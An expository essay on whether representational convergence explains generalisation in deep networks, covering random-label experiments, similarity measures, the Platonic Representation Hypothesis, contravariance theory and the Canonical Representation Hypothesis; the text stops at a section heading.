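# Whether representational convergence explains generalisation in deep networks

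## Generalisation, representations and what convergence means

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The last list is the network's answer, such as a class for a photograph or a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Trained networks often give good answers on other examples too, which is called generalisation, although nothing in this description guarantees it. Networks from separate training runs also often resemble each other internally, which isn't guaranteed either. This resemblance is called representational convergence, and the question is whether it explains generalisation.

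Neither generalisation nor representational convergence has a settled theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is on its way, but concede that the field still has "no unified scientific framework" for why networks perform so well, and list shared representations among the regularities that need explaining. An argument from convergence to generalisation therefore uses one unexplained phenomenon to explain another. This doesn't invalidate the argument, but whatever causes convergence may turn out to be most of the explanation for generalisation.

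### The random-label puzzle

Test error is the share of wrong answers on data not used in training, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, if ten classes are equally common in the training and test data, a classifier that gives every picture the same one of those labels is wrong 90% of the time on both, so its gap is zero.

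The modern puzzle about generalisation took shape with a simple experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a truck might be labelled a bird, and trained again with the same architecture, size, optimiser and settings. The network again got every training image right, but only 9.78% of the test images, about what guessing would give. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.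 On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception model fitted 95.20% of roughly a million random labels.

The network's success on the true labels needs explaining, because the same network could have memorised them without generalising. No function could predict random labels, so its failure on those needs no separate explanation.

Classical learning theory explains generalisation in terms of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low enough relative to the amount of data, training error is a reliable guide to test error for every function in the class at once. (Statisticians call this guarantee uniform convergence, which is unrelated to the convergence of representations.) But capacity is the same in both of the runs that Zhang and colleagues compared, so it cannot explain the difference between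 them. One common measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is based on how well a class can fit random labels. Their networks fitted random labels perfectly, so the measure is near its maximum and the bound it gives is uninformative. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained function changes when one training example is replaced, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

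Explicit restraints on the network explain too little of its generalisation to save the classical account. Removing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images lowered test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. A plain fully connected network with slightly more weights also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.39% on the test images, 33 points below the first network without those restraints.

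The puzzle is still open. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the newer explanations, most of which hold that training tends to select simple functions among those that fit the data. It finds no theorem connecting the relevant kinds of simplicity to low test error. Any correct explanation has to address which of the many perfectly fitting functions training selects when the labels are real, and that is a reason to look inside the network.

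### A network with two hidden units

A small example is enough to define the terms. Suppose a network takes one number $x$ as input, has one hidden layer with two units, $h_1 = \max(0, a_1 x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a_2 x)$, and outputs $f(x) = b_1 h_1 + b_2 h_2$. Network A has the weights $a = (1, -1)$ and $b = (1, 1)$. Its first unit responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones, and the output is the absolute value $|x|$.

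The *representation* of an input is the vector of activations that a layer produces for it. In network A the input 2 has the representation $(2, 0)$ and the input −1 has $(0, 1)$.

Network B has $a = (1, -10)$ and $b = (1, 1/10)$. Its representation of −1 is $(0, 10)$, but the output weight of $1/10$ undoes the enlargement. B therefore also computes $|x|$ for every $x$, and its outputs are identical to A's.

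The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. Here, as in every network of practical interest, it maps many settings to the same function. A *parameterisation* is a way of writing a set of functions in terms of adjustable numbers. The four weights are one parameterisation of this family. Each function in the family consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so the two slopes are another parameterisation, with two numbers instead of four and no hidden layer.

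Two networks can therefore produce the same outputs from different representations, or different outputs from the same representations. A and B agree on every output but have different hidden representations. Changing A's output weights to $(1, -1)$ leaves its hidden representation unchanged but makes the output $x$ itself, which is wrong as an absolute value for every negative input. Real networks can differ even more, because training constrains their outputs only on the training data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that two models can learn the same mapping on the training set and still develop distinct internal representations. For example, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence, were trained on the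 same tasks, yet their representations clustered by architecture.

### What counts as the same representation

If A and B differ only in the scale of one unit, it seems pedantic to call their representations different. The order of the units seems similarly unimportant, since swapping A's two hidden units along with their output weights doesn't change the function. Any comparison must at least ignore permutations, or it will report differences that are only in how the units are numbered.

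*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) presents and rejects an argument that a measure of similarity should ignore every invertible linear map. In this argument, a layer's activations form a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit, which the next layer multiplies by weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $X$ by $XM$ and $W$ by $M^{-1}W$ makes no difference to the next layer, because the product is unchanged: $XM M^{-1}W = XW$.

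Kornblith and colleagues have one practical objection to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, such a measure gives the same score to any two representations of full rank, and many convolutional layers are that wide. Their more fundamental objection is that these maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching one direction changes what the network learns next. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a routine rescaling step, is an invertible linear map that changes how a network behaves. Kornblith and colleagues choose to ignore uniform changes of scale, as well as rotations and reflections, which include permutations and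 preserve all distances between inputs.

Their measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers for the same $n$ inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the overlap between two tables, one per network, that list the inner product of every pair of inputs. CKA is thus, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

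Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change the result. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions with little variance. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that this step removes the full invariance, because a linear map can change which directions are kept.

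Kornblith and colleagues compared these measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, depending on how the correlations were averaged. The test assumes, reasonably, that layers in the same position should match. But all the measures did tolerably well on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also points out that a high CKA score on a finite sample generally shows similarity only on the inputs in that sample.

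CKA counts every pair of inputs, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues doubted that two models need to agree on the precise similarity of an orange and Bill Gates, and preferred a measure that looks only at neighbours. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in representation $X$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, in the notation of You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, is

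$$S(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means every point has the same neighbours in both spaces, and a score of 0 means no neighbours overlap. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, unrelated representations would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance. That is about 0.01 for the ten neighbours and roughly 1,000 inputs that Huh and colleagues used (calculated here, not taken from their paper). The score depends only on which points are neighbours, not on how far apart they are.

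Model stitching is a different sort of test. It takes the early layers of one network, adds a small trained map, usually linear apart from a constant shift, and feeds the result into the late layers of another. If the hybrid is still accurate, the second network can use what the first one computes. The scores for networks A and B on the three inputs −1, 0 and 2, worked out from the definitions, show how far these measures can diverge:

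| Measure | What it ignores | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.49 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | anything that keeps the neighbour lists | 0.67 |
| Model stitching | whatever the trained map can undo | no loss |

These are two networks that compute the same function everywhere. (The CCA score deserves little credit, since with three inputs and two units CCA gives 1 to almost any pair.)

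*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) warns that depth and width can also confound similarity measures, so a raw score needs a baseline. You et al. compute one by shuffling which input in one model corresponds to which in the other, recomputing the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeating this many times. They take a high quantile $c$ of the resulting scores and convert an observed score $T$ to $(T-c)/(1-c)$, or to zero if $T$ is below $c$. This matters most when comparing models of different sizes, because a deeper model has more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high score by luck.

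### Three things called convergence

You et al. say that representational convergence "remains underspecified", by which they mean that different measures track different kinds of similarity. The word "convergence" also covers three different comparisons.

The narrowest form of convergence is agreement between training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning. The four copies reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84% on held-out ImageNet pictures. The researchers then paired each unit in one copy with the unit in another whose activations correlated most closely with its own. In the first layer, 17% of the units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose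 to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Matching single units by correlation can miss convergence because it allows for differences in the units' order, scale and offset, but not for a rotation, which mixes units together. When Li and colleagues instead predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, they needed only a few units in the early layers, with an average of 4.7 out of 96 in the first. Small groups of units covered the same subspace in both networks, but the individual units had different directions within it. In the three deeper layers, linear prediction did poorly even with no restriction on how many units it could use, for reasons the researchers said they did not fully understand. Because all four networks generalised about equally well, the experiment could show how much agreement accompanies a given level of accuracy,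 but not whether more agreement goes with better accuracy.

Convergence can also refer to similarity between models that differ in architecture, size or training data. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations, and that networks trained on two different image collections were similar in their early layers but not their later ones. The most ambitious claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which capable models of images and of text approach one shared statistical model of reality.

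Finally, convergence can mean that a single layer approaches a canonical form, a particular arrangement that training is supposed to produce whatever the layer's starting point. Researchers measure this by comparing matrices within the layer, without a second network. Under the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, for example, a layer's activations, weights and gradients come to align with one another. Another example is neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class shrink to a point.

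A canonical form can make runs agree, but only if it is specific enough. Suppose training always made each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in size in the two-unit network. Then A would be the only way to compute $|x|$, apart from the order of the units, so any two runs that learned $|x|$ would match. Runs that all met a looser condition might still have quite different representations.

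### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis says that training causes convergence, which in turn causes generalisation. Taken literally, this is odd if convergence means agreement between networks, because similarity is a property of a pair, and deleting one network wouldn't change the other's test error. The charitable reading is that training confines separate runs to a small region of possible representations, and that something about this region leads to low test error. The difficulty doesn't arise if convergence means reaching a canonical form, since a single network can have one.

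Few authors claim that representational convergence explains generalisation. Huh and colleagues come close when they argue that fewer representations can cope with more data and more tasks, and that this narrower set "also generalizes better". But on that account the data cause both the narrowing and the good predictions, so it does not follow that networks predict well *because* they agree.

The same correlation could arise in other ways. Generalisation may cause convergence, since networks that generalise will resemble each other if only a few representations allow good predictions about the world. Bansal and colleagues (2021) called the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world alike the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Convergence and generalisation may also have a common cause, most obviously a preference in training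 for simple functions, which might make separate runs converge and lower test error without either effect depending on the other. Or the correlation may be an artefact of measurement, if larger models score higher on similarity because of their depth and width and also happen to predict better.

A survey of existing models can hardly separate these possibilities, because size, data and training method all vary together. It is more informative to study cases where convergence changes while the other factors stay fixed, or where networks converge but fail to generalise. If networks trained separately on the same random labels had representations as similar to one another as those of networks trained on the true labels, convergence could not be sufficient for generalisation.

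## The view that networks generalise because they converge on the structure of the data

Photographs, captions and held-out test examples are all records of the same world. A network that captured the regularities of that world would predict well on new data and would resemble any other network that captured them. This idea underlies the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues named after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and models learn increasingly accurate representations of the world that casts them.

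In the hypothesis, the shared statistical model of reality is a representation of the joint distribution of the events that generate the data. This description leaves much unspecified, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what object the representations converge to. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, which they derive for a simplified world.

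### An idealised world of events

The simplified world is a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Models have access only to observations of these events, such as pictures or words. Each kind of observation is a deterministic and bijective function of the event, so one could work back from any picture or description to the exact event.

Two observations co-occur if they fall within a fixed window of time. Let $P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b)$ be the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of $x_a$ and $x_b$, and let $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ be how common each is on its own. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell co-occurring pairs from pairs drawn independently at random. It assigns a vector $f(x)$ to each observation, and its score for a pair is the inner product of the two vectors. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that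 the pair really co-occurred. If a share $p$ of the training pairs are real, Bayes' rule gives

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{p\,P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)} = K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) + \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where

$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) = \log\frac{P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}$$

is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the pair. It measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For example, suppose umbrellas make up 10% of observations, rain makes up another 10%, and the pair of umbrella and rain makes up 5% of co-occurring pairs. Chance would give 1%, so the PMI is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. If half the training pairs are real, the ideal learner puts the odds that an umbrella and rain co-occurred at five to one.

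Because observations are bijective, the pictures of two events co-occur exactly as often as the events do, and so do the words for them. Pictures, words and events therefore all have the same table of PMI values. A vision model and a language model that never shared any data would end up with the same table of inner products, except for an added constant. CKA subtracts averages, which removes the constant, so it would give the two models a score of exactly 1. This score is an inference from CKA's definition, not a claim in the paper.

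The derivation needs one more assumption, because a table of inner products between vectors cannot have negative eigenvalues, but some PMI tables do. Huh and colleagues prove that a PMI table has no negative eigenvalues if the world is smooth enough, but their condition is severe. Distinct events must not co-occur more often than chance, as umbrellas and rain do. The PMI values of different pairs must also be nearly equal. With 1,000 equally common events, and no pair co-occurring at less than a tenth of the chance rate, the values must differ by less than 0.01 (calculated here from their inequality). Huh and colleagues call the condition "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed, since models could converge without representing the table exactly.

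"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests the idea on real data, using colours. The researchers counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, computed the PMI values, and turned these into a three-dimensional map of the colours. They made similar maps from two language models' embeddings of 20 colour words. All the maps looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space designed to match the differences that people perceive. This shows that pictures and text can carry the same structure, but the test was small, and the researchers rotated, scaled and flipped each map for the best fit before comparing them by eye.

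However, the derivation is an argument that generalisation causes convergence, rather than the reverse. It starts with a learner that has reached the best possible score on the true probabilities, with "sufficient data and optimization". Such a learner already generalises perfectly, and the derivation concludes that it will agree with others like it. A learner that had merely memorised its training pairs would have a different table.

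### Three pressures towards agreement

Real models don't live in this world, so Huh and colleagues give three further reasons to expect convergence.

The multitask scaling hypothesis holds that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Each training example and each task rules out some representations, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" adds that some common training methods pose many tasks at once. Predicting the next word, for instance, can require some grammar, geography or arithmetic, depending on the sentence.

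The capacity hypothesis is that bigger models are more likely to converge than smaller ones. If one representation is the best for a given training objective, two large models can both learn it, even if their architectures differ, whereas two small models may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead. This argument depends on there being one best representation, which *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies as the assumption behind strong claims of universality. The alternative is partial alignment, in which some systems share a representation and others don't.

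More capacity can also work against convergence, because a large network can compute the same function in many more ways than a small one. Huh and colleagues ask what would stop a model with a billion weights from learning an overly complicated representation unlike any other. They answer with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Large models should therefore end up with a small subset of the representations available to them. The capacity argument depends on this bias, which might well lower test error without convergence contributing.

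### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

The multitask hypothesis is a version of what Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the contravariance principle. They wanted to explain why networks trained only to classify images predict the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex. They propose that image classification is so demanding that brains and networks had to solve it in similar ways. Almost any network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so two networks that can do so may have little in common. Far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, so those that can are more likely to resemble each other.

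Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. The harder task therefore has no more solutions than the easier one, and they acknowledge that this principle is a tautology. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

However, a task with fewer solutions doesn't necessarily have more similar ones. For example, an easy task might have ten solutions, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. If a harder task eliminates eight of the nine, the remaining two are further apart than a typical pair was before. Cao and Yamins state the principle in terms of the "dispersion" of solutions, which includes both their number and their variety, but the tautology establishes only the part about number. They treat it as an empirical question whether a task's landscape of solutions has one peak or several distant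 ones.

They also give the opposite advice to Huh and colleagues about network size. Shrinking a network is another way of constraining it, and they expect their method to work best with networks just large enough for the task. Under the capacity hypothesis, larger networks should converge more. Both could be right if the bias towards simplicity makes a large network behave like a small one, but the principle alone gives no reason to expect that.

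Cao and Yamins don't apply their definition to generalisation. Under that definition, labelling every possible photograph correctly is a harder task than fitting the training set, because any network that does the first also does the second. By the principle, the networks that generalise perfectly are no more numerous than those that fit the training set, and they may be more alike. But training rewards success only on the easier task, and the principle doesn't explain why training should end at a solution to the harder one.

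### A theorem for networks without spare units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems. They distinguish weak alignment, in which an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which the individual units match one to one apart from scale. Networks A and B of the previous section are strongly aligned, because B's second unit is A's second unit multiplied by ten.

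Their measure of difficulty is the number of units that a task forces a layer to use. A unit of the type $\max(0, z)$ counts as used if its input $z$ crosses zero on the task's data and if the next layer gives its output a weight other than zero. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can get its loss below a chosen level, and let $d$ be the number of units in the layer. Suppose that two networks reach that loss and are weakly aligned at this layer and the next. Then, given some technical conditions,

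$$\text{share of units that match one to one} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

If the task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, for example, at least 80 of them have a counterpart in the other network. This is because each used unit puts a bend in the layer's response where the unit's input crosses zero. An affine map can stretch, rotate or shift a response, but it can't remove a bend. If affine maps connect the two networks both before and after the bends, the bends must be in the same places.

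This result assumes that two neighbouring layers are already weakly aligned. A second theorem, on what Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, removes most of that assumption. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, and no layer contains redundant units, then the layers before it are strongly aligned as well, one after another back towards the input. Exceptions exist, but they occupy a set of weight settings with zero volume. (Yamins and Nayebi found key steps of the proof while exploring the problem with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, and say that they verified the final version themselves.)

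The result is an impressive strengthening of a tautology, but it depends on its conditions. Most networks have spare units by design, and it is unknown whether trained networks are close enough to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They think $m/d$ is often moderate or high, but haven't measured it. Training also doesn't pick weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptional settings, although they see no reason to think so. And when the last layers agree only approximately, the error can grow at each layer going backwards. They don't calculate the actual constants, but if the error doubled at each of five layers, for example, the squared error would grow by a factor of 1,024.

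More importantly for generalisation, the theorems concern two networks that already perform the same task on the same inputs, and they don't depend on whether the labels are true. Memorising random labels presumably takes at least as many units as learning real ones, so by this measure it is a hard task. If the technical conditions carry over to a finite list of pictures, two minimal networks that had memorised the same random labels should align too, and neither would generalise. Yamins and Nayebi don't discuss this case. They come closest to a claim about generalisation when they suggest that $m/d$ is a better proxy for test performance than for the number of weights. They base this on the fact that larger language models, given more data and computing power, keep improving on held-out text, which suggests that the extra units are useful.

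Contravariance is also narrower in scope than the Platonic hypothesis. It concerns two solutions to one task, whereas Huh and colleagues compare models with different tasks and different data. Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker agreement in that case, and no comparable theorem exists for it outside the idealised world.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas suggest the following explanation of generalisation:

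1. Training data and new data share structure, because one world generates both.
2. Few representations capture that structure.
3. Training finds one of them.
4. A network whose representation captures the structure predicts new data well.

It follows that trained networks generalise. None of the three works sets out the argument in this form, and they support its premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Huh and colleagues | Cao and Yamins | *Contravariance Theory* |
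|---|---|---|---|
| Shared structure | Assert it | Added here | Added here |
| Few representations capture it | Assert it for models with many tasks | Assert it for hard tasks, but not uniqueness | Proves a version for minimal networks on one task |
| Training finds one | Assert it, citing capacity and simplicity bias | Assume successful networks | Assumes successful networks |
| Capturing it gives good predictions | Assert it | Added here | Added here |

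The conclusion that networks generalise doesn't need the premise that few representations capture the structure of the data. If a million dissimilar representations captured it equally well and each training run found a different one, every network would still generalise, though no two would agree. Networks generalise because each has captured the structure, and the scarcity of such representations explains only why they converge. In this version of the argument, convergence is a result of capturing the structure rather than a cause of generalisation.

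A defender could reply that narrowness matters at an earlier stage, because the training data may rule out so many representations that only good ones remain. Any network that fits the data would then have to generalise. Huh and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they connect the narrower set of solutions to better generalisation, since they argue in the same passage that models which improve on more and more training data also improve on reality at large.

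The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues count against this reply, at least for networks like theirs. Those networks could fit partly random labels, so some settings of their weights must label half of a set of photographs correctly and most of the other half wrongly. A network trained only on the first half could have reached one of those settings with no training errors. Since the training data did not rule out these bad solutions, something else about training must explain why the network avoided them.

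The reply is more plausible for models trained on far more data than they could memorise, and Huh and colleagues have internet-scale data in mind. But low error on that much data is already a good guide to the error on new data from the same source, and equally so whether or not the models have anything in common internally.

Convergence may still be evidence of generalisation even if it doesn't cause it. Cao and Yamins borrow the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which is that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory had nothing right. They argue that an image classifier's ability to predict neural activity would be a remarkable coincidence if the demands of the task had not shaped both the classifier and the brain. Similarly, two networks would be unlikely to develop the same representations if each had picked up on accidents of its own training run.

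The common influence could be a quirk of the data, the architecture or the training method rather than the structure of the world. Cao and Yamins raise the same worry about brains, where a feature may persist because of evolutionary history even though the task would have allowed others. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that similarity between models isn't enough to show that they represent reality at all.

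### Where the hypothesis does not apply

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument holds strictly only for bijective observations, and that real observations lose information. A description can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't converge completely if one has information that the other lacks. Huh and colleagues suggest that the agreement between two models' representations is limited by how much information their data share and by the capacity of each model. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. The representations of language and vision models agreed more when the captions were longer, as one would expect if missing information were partly responsible for the disagreement.

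The mutual nearest-neighbour score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In the theory's idealised world, models agree about the similarity of every pair of observations, but the score reflects only shared neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative in which only local neighbourhoods converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the evidence does not settle whether representations also converge globally.

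Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among models that perform well on many tasks, and of their concessions this one matters most for generalisation. A system that predicts protein structures may share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane. For a single purpose, shortcuts or effective representations "detached from reality" may work better than a faithful model of the world. So a specialised system can be good at its task without converging with the others. The networks in the random-label experiments were specialised too, and those trained on the true labels still generalised well.

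## The view that training noise drives each layer to a canonical form

On the Platonic view, networks agree because the data leave them few good representations. Another possibility is that the training procedure pushes each layer into a particular arrangement, almost regardless of the task. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The noise in these estimates may favour some arrangements of the weights over others that fit the data equally well. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025) describe one such arrangement in their Canonical Representation Hypothesis (CRH). They suggest that it occurs in most hidden layers, independently of the task, the architecture and the loss function.

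### Three matrices and six relations

Take a layer that multiplies its incoming activations $h_a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give outgoing activations $h_b = Wh_a$. For each example, let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the negative gradients of the loss with respect to these activations. They point in the direction in which a small change in the activations would reduce the loss fastest. The CRH concerns three matrices on each side of the layer:

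$$H_a = \mathbb{E}[h_a h_a^{\top}], \quad G_a = \mathbb{E}[g_a g_a^{\top}], \quad Z_a = W^{\top}W,$$
$$H_b = \mathbb{E}[h_b h_b^{\top}], \quad G_b = \mathbb{E}[g_b g_b^{\top}], \quad Z_b = WW^{\top},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. $H$ is large in the directions in which the activations are large. (In their experiments the researchers subtract the averages first, which makes $H$ and $G$ covariances.) $G$ is large in the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. $Z_a$ shows which incoming directions the weights amplify, and $Z_b$ shows which outgoing directions they feed most strongly.

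Under the CRH, the three matrices on each side are proportional to one another, which makes six relations:

| Relation | Incoming side | Outgoing side |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and gradient | $H_a \propto G_a$ | $H_b \propto G_b$ |
| Representation and weights | $H_a \propto Z_a$ | $H_b \propto Z_b$ |
| Gradient and weights | $G_a \propto Z_a$ | $G_b \propto Z_b$ |

For example, if the outgoing activations vary most in one direction, the loss must also be most sensitive to that direction, and the weights must feed it most strongly. An untrained network doesn't have this pattern, because how much a unit varies is unrelated to how much the loss depends on it.

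Together, the six relations force a layer's activations to vary equally in every direction of some subspace and not at all outside it. By definition $H_b = WH_aW^{\top}$, so if $H_a \propto Z_a$, then $H_b \propto WW^{\top}WW^{\top} = Z_b^2$. But the CRH also requires $H_b \propto Z_b$, so $Z_b$ must be proportional to its own square, which means that its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. For example, the activations of a canonical layer of 100 units might vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the other ninety. The layer's weights only rotate and uniformly rescale what arrives in that subspace.

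### Noise against weight decay

The argument for the CRH starts with a single step of training on a single example. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\gamma$, the step changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(g_b h_a^{\top} - \gamma W).$$

If $h_a$ stays roughly the same, the example's outgoing activation becomes $(1-\eta\gamma)h_b + \eta\lVert h_a\rVert^2 g_b$. Weight decay has shrunk it a little, and the gradient has added something. Late in training, Ziyin and colleagues assume, these changes no longer alter the average of $h_b h_b^{\top}$. Writing $z$ for the average of $\lVert h_a\rVert^2$ and dropping the smallest terms, this gives

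$$z\,\mathbb{E}[g_b h_b^{\top} + h_b g_b^{\top}] + \eta z^2 G_b = 2\gamma H_b.$$

The first term is the effect of learning. The second is the effect of noise, which always expands the representation because it depends on the square of the gradient. Gradients from different examples therefore don't cancel in this term, even when they point in opposite directions. Weight decay, on the right-hand side, contracts the representation.

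The full hypothesis needs three more assumptions. One is that $\lVert h_a\rVert$ and $\lVert g_b\rVert$ are about the same for every example. Another is that the weights have reached a local minimum, so that $\Delta W$ averages zero, from which it follows that $\mathbb{E}[g_b h_b^{\top}] = \gamma Z_b$. The last is that $WW^{\top}$ and $W^{\top}W$ have also stopped changing on average, which gives $zG_b = \gamma^2 Z_b$. Putting these into the balance yields

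$$H_b = z\left(1 + \tfrac{\eta\gamma}{2}\right)Z_b, \qquad G_b = \frac{\gamma^2}{z}\,Z_b,$$

so all three outgoing matrices are proportional. A mirror-image argument covers the incoming side. The proof doesn't depend on the loss function, the architecture or the type of activation, which Ziyin and colleagues count as one of its strengths.

The assumptions are much stronger than they look. Gradients are unlikely to be equal in size when a classifier labels most of its training images with near certainty and gets a few wrong. More seriously, the weights can meet the last two conditions together only if the updates have no variance. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a primary reason for the CRH to fail, but the consequences seem worse than they suggest. A single example contributes the matrix $g_b h_a^{\top}$, which has rank one. If every example's update were exactly zero, $W$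 would have to be a multiple of that matrix and so also have rank one (an inference from their proof, not a point they make). Yet the ten outputs of their own image classifier vary about equally and independently, which weights of rank one could not produce.

The proof also accounts for each update's effect only on the example that caused it. In a real network, the same update changes the representations of all the other examples too. $H$ could be steady overall because each example's representation moves when the network trains on that example and drifts back while it trains on others, in which case the balance above need not hold. So the theorem suggests a mechanism but cannot literally explain why trained layers satisfy the CRH. The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly experimental.

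### Power laws when some relations fail

Ziyin and colleagues don't expect all six relations to hold in every layer. They prove that if one relation on each side holds, power laws relate all the matrices, at least within a subspace. They call the general claim that layers obey such laws the Polynomial Alignment Hypothesis.

Suppose that $H_a \propto Z_a$ and $H_b \propto G_b$, and that the other relations fail. As before, $H_b \propto Z_b^2$, so $G_b \propto Z_b^2$ as well. The chain rule gives $g_a = W^{\top}g_b$, and therefore

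$$G_a = W^{\top}G_bW \propto W^{\top}Z_b^2W = Z_a^3.$$

If one direction had twice the eigenvalue of another in $Z_a$, it would have eight times the eigenvalue in $G_a$. Picking one relation from each side gives nine combinations, each with its own set of exponents between −1 and 3. The researchers compare these combinations to phases of matter, which physicists also classify by their exponents.

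They looked for these laws in a six-layer transformer. In the first layer, the eigenvalues of $H_b$ grew roughly as the cube of those of $G_b$. In the second layer they grew as the square, and from the third layer on they grew in proportion. Almost all the positive exponents the team observed across its experiments lay between 1/3 and 3, the range the theorem allows. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the range is wide and the theory doesn't predict which phase a layer will be in.

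### Which layers comply

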